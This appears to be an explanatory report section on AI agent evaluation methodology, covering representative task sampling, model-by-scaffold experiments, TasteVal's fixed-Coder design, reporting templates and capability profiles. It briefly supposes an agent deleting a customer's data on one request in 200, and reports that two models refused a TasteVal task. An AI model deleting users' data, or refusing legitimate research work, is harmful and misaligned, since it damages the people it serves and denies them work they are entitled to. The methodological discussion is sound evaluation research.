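For an AI benchmark, representative design would mean listing every request that a firm's programmers received last year and drawing, say, 100 at random. Testers would restore the files, messages and permissions as they were at the time of each request, provide someone to answer the agent's questions, and grade the results as the firm would. They could not drop a request for being vague or hard to grade, as SWE-bench Verified did.

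*The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies the idea to apps that tell people whether to see a doctor about their symptoms. Testers usually write the cases themselves and may vary features such as age independently of disease. Older people are more likely to have certain diseases, so someone who relies on that link may do worse when testers remove it. RepVig instead takes its cases from real situations.

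Representative tests take a lot of work. If an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks, a random sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 10 points, and halving that margin takes 400 tasks. If an expert needs two hours to grade each result, grading takes 800 hours per model. Random samples can also miss rare events, a problem that *Keep it real* (Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson, 2020) acknowledges. If one request in 200 would lead the agent to delete a customer's data, a sample of 100 requests would include no such request about 61% of the time.

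Reweighting an existing benchmark takes less work. Suppose an agent completes 90% of clear requests and 30% of vague ones. On a benchmark where 80% of requests are clear, it scores 78%. In an office where only 30% are clear, it would complete 48% at the same rates. This estimate holds only if the office's vague requests are about as hard as the benchmark's. Waymo similarly weights human crash rates by where its cars drive.

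A natural sample is also poor at showing causes, because features that occur together in life stay together in the sample. If vague requests mostly concern old, undocumented code, the results won't show whether the vagueness or the code makes the agent fail. Brunswik wanted to separate such causes afterwards with statistics, but METR's analysis of messy tasks shows how uncertain that can be. Nastase and colleagues want natural settings to come first, but they still value controlled experiments for testing explanations. A tester could likewise use a representative sample to find out how often an agent fails and what was missing when it did, then add or remove that one thing to test whether it caused the failures.

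### Changing one part at a time

A controlled test of scaffolds should run every model in every scaffold, on the same tasks. The score of model *m* in scaffold *s* then has four parts besides chance:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms} + \text{noise}$$

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a* is how much better than average the model is, *b* is the same for the scaffold, and *c* is how well that model suits that scaffold. In the earlier invented example, tools added 50 points to the stronger model's success rate and 10 to the weaker model's. The 40-point difference is the interaction between models and tools, which a test with only one model cannot measure.

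An interaction, meaning a difference in how much a scaffold helps each model, is harder to measure than the scaffold's average effect. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks in each of two scaffolds, with success rates near 50%. Each score then has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the average effect also has a standard error of about 5 points, but the interaction's is about 10, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many tasks. Using the same tasks throughout helps because some of the noise cancels out. Testers also have to repeat runs, or they may mistake noise for an interaction.

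The logs of a crossed experiment can also help show whether failures come from the model or the harness. Vats and Golev found that each harness had its own typical failures, which were the same with both models. For example, runs in OpenCode often got stuck in idle loops or ran out of time. Someone who had tested a model only in OpenCode might have blamed the model for these failures.

Removing supports one at a time is simpler, but it can miss supports that replace each other. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as usual when only its file-editing tools were removed, and when only the command line was removed. It probably still needed one of the two, because with both removed it would have had no way to change the code. Testing every combination of five supports takes 32 setups. A reasonable compromise is to test the full setup, each single removal and each removal of a pair, which takes 16.

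### Giving every model the same coder

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is designed to measure how well models choose experiments in AI research, separately from how well they write code. The model under test, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher cannot run experiments itself or see the Coder's code, and other language models check the messages in both directions.

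The benchmark has eight tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder, and took the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Their main measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip time the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{chip time the model needs to reach it}}$$

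where the score is the final one of whichever did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both trends come from the same runs. They can differ this much if scores rise slowly late in a run, because a slightly better researcher then matches the expert's final score much sooner. Even with the Coder held fixed, a forecaster therefore has to decide whether "research ability" means speed or quality.

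To check whether splitting the work distorts the results, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 with the split. This rules out only a large distortion, because within the margin of error the split could have lowered the multiplier by about 30% or raised it by about 65%. The split should also matter least in this test, since the Researcher and Coder were the same model. An old model in the Researcher role gets a Coder that programs far better than it does, while Opus 4.8 may hold back a next-generation Researcher. The multiplier is therefore a good way to compare models as designers of experiments, but it doesn't show what each could do alone.

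TasteVal also ran four tasks without the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, either drop could be due to chance. If the true effect is roughly a halving, and progress is equally fast without the scoring signal, removing the signal sets models back about three months at the recent pace. The human baseline still had the signal, so these figures probably understate how the models would compare with experts who lacked it too.

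Both models tried to replace the lost support by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score badly. So the experiment measured how well each model could compensate for the missing support, which is what an employer without a ready-made score would want to know.

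### Publishing two scores and the conditions behind them

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* can show a model's results in both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, so readers can see how much retained reasoning helps that model on those games.

A model could do worse than the lower score or better than the higher one, because an office may offer less support than the Standard harness, and a better harness than the Provider Adapter may exist. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) makes the general point by distinguishing the performance of a tested procedure from the best performance possible on the same budget.

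Choosing the best of several scores also biases the result upward. If five scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be nearly 6 points too high on average. Testers can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on practice tasks and reporting its score on new ones.

Both scores depend on budgets and on how testers treat missing results. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that agent evaluations must control for cost, citing a coding agent whose developers capped each run at $4. ARC Prize shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and counts tasks a model did not finish as wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn instead left out a task that two models refused to do. Either rule can be sensible, but readers need to know which one applies.

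*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, from the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, proposes a standard way to record such conditions. Its framework divides an agent's performance among the Model, the Scaffold and the World Reference (MSW). For the Riemann proof, Claude would be the model, the software that ran it would be the scaffold, and Mathlib would probably belong to the world reference. A reporting template covers identity, policy, budget and trace. A completed template might give the exact model version, the rules for using tools and asking people for help, the number of tokens used, and a log of what the agent did.

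The researchers used the framework to audit public reports that AI had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the reports lacked the information needed to distinguish the model's contribution from the environment's. For OpenAI's October manuscripts, one line in a template could have made clear how much the model used Lean while searching for its proofs.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a similar minimum standard with more emphasis on consequences. Reports would state whether the agent had network access and could affect other people, how often someone intervened, and how serious the failures were. They would also distinguish between tasks the agent attempted, tasks it completed, tasks it completed within the rules, and tasks whose completion passed an outside check.

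Templates can't establish how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the person steering it. A full record of the Riemann proof would show when Alpöge steered Claude, but not what Claude would have found without him. Finding that out would require rerunning the search without his steering. A good record makes such a rerun possible, and keeping one takes far fewer resources than the rerun itself.

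### Profiles of what a system can do

All these methods describe results on tasks already run, whereas *capability profiles* aim to predict results on new tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to high jumping in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of their attempts is little help in predicting their next jump unless we also know the heights of the bars. If we know that they can reliably clear two metres, we can predict that they will probably fail at three.

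The method first rates how much each test question demands of several abilities, such as language or planning, on a scale from 0 to 5. In an earlier system called ADeLe, experts wrote the rating rules and a language model applied them to thousands of questions. A second method, Measurement Layouts, then works backwards from the questions a system got right and wrong to estimate its level on each ability. With only one ability, and leaving out a constant for overall difficulty, the chance of success is

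$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c-d)}}$$

where *c* is the system's capability and *d* is the task's demand. A system with a capability of 3 has an 88% chance at a task with a demand of 1, 50% at a demand of 3 and 27% at a demand of 4.

Most tasks need several abilities, so the method also needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a task demands 2 in language and 4 in planning, and a system has 5 in language and 2 in planning. It exceeds the language demand by 3 and falls short on planning by 2. Prunty and colleagues use a "soft minimum", which lies between averaging these margins and counting only the worst one:

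| Rule for combining the margins | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 62% |
| Soft minimum, as in the study | −1.3 | 21% |
| Worst margin only | −2 | 12% |

The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether good language can make up for poor planning. The researchers chose their rule because it accurately recovered the abilities of simulated systems. But those systems followed the same rule, so this shows that the calculation works, not that real systems follow the rule.

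For the study, published in August 2026, researchers tested six models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions. All six were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about objects. The researchers also asked 410 employees in six kinds of work to pick their most important activities and divide 100 points among the abilities each activity needs.

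In the combined results, Gemini 3.1 Pro suited all 18 work activities best and Gemini 3 Flash came second on each. That is slightly disappointing for the method, since a single overall score would have led an employer to the same choice. Profiles would be more useful for choosing between systems with different strengths, or for deciding which activities to try first.

The employees rated how important an ability was, not how much of it the task demanded. A receptionist may rate language as most important even though the job needs only simple sentences. The suitability scores can therefore rank systems and activities, but they do not estimate the chance of success. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot.

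Even direct ratings of demand can be wrong. The study used two language models to rate tasks and dropped two of its 18 abilities because their ratings did not agree. Near the middle of the curve, an error of one level changes the predicted chance of success from 50% to 27% or 73%. The ratings also describe what a task demands of a person, and a model may do the task in another way, so a task that most people would rate as very easy, such as counting coffee mugs, may be hard for a model.

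The method also assumes that an ability carries over between tasks with the same demands. A profile would therefore have been wrong about the family of questions in Humanity's First Exam where most models did badly on only one variant. Those questions were unusual, but work includes unusual cases too. None of the questions in the workplace study reached the top level of demand on any of the combined abilities, so predictions for the hardest work would have to extrapolate.

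Scaffolds are a further complication because the six models had none. Prunty and colleagues give the example of software that tracks out-of-sight objects so that the model doesn't have to. Such a tool could remove the demand the model could not meet without changing the model's profile. A forecaster would have to profile the whole agent or rate the task again with the tool in place.

Researchers could test all these assumptions at once by estimating profiles from one set of benchmarks and predicting results in a workplace not used in the estimates. If the assumptions hold, AI systems should complete about 70% of the tasks with a predicted 70% chance of success, and the predictions should be more accurate than those based on an average benchmark score.

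### Choosing a method for the purpose

To compare models, testers need to give each one the same tasks and budget, and preferably try several scaffolds. The tasks do not have to resemble the work of any particular office, but the ranking may not hold in an office where the work is very different. A fixed partner such as TasteVal's Coder is useful when testers want to compare models on one skill.

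Testers who want to estimate the most a model could do, for example before releasing one that might help with cyberattacks, should give it the best support they can find. They should use generous budgets, keep improving the scaffold on practice tasks and fix spurious failures. A single genuine success then shows that the model can do the task, while failures are weaker evidence that it can't. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all of 30 independent attempts about 4% of the time, and somebody else may have a better scaffold.

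To predict how well an agent will do in a particular workplace, an employer should test it on a sample of tasks from that workplace, with the tools, permissions and staff it will have there. People who do the work can help decide what counts as success, as journalists did in *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025). Thirty tasks would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is enough to tell a useful agent from a hopeless one. The employer should also repeat the test without any support that may not last. If one experienced engineer answers all the agent's questions and plans to retire next year, the result without that engineer is the better forecast.
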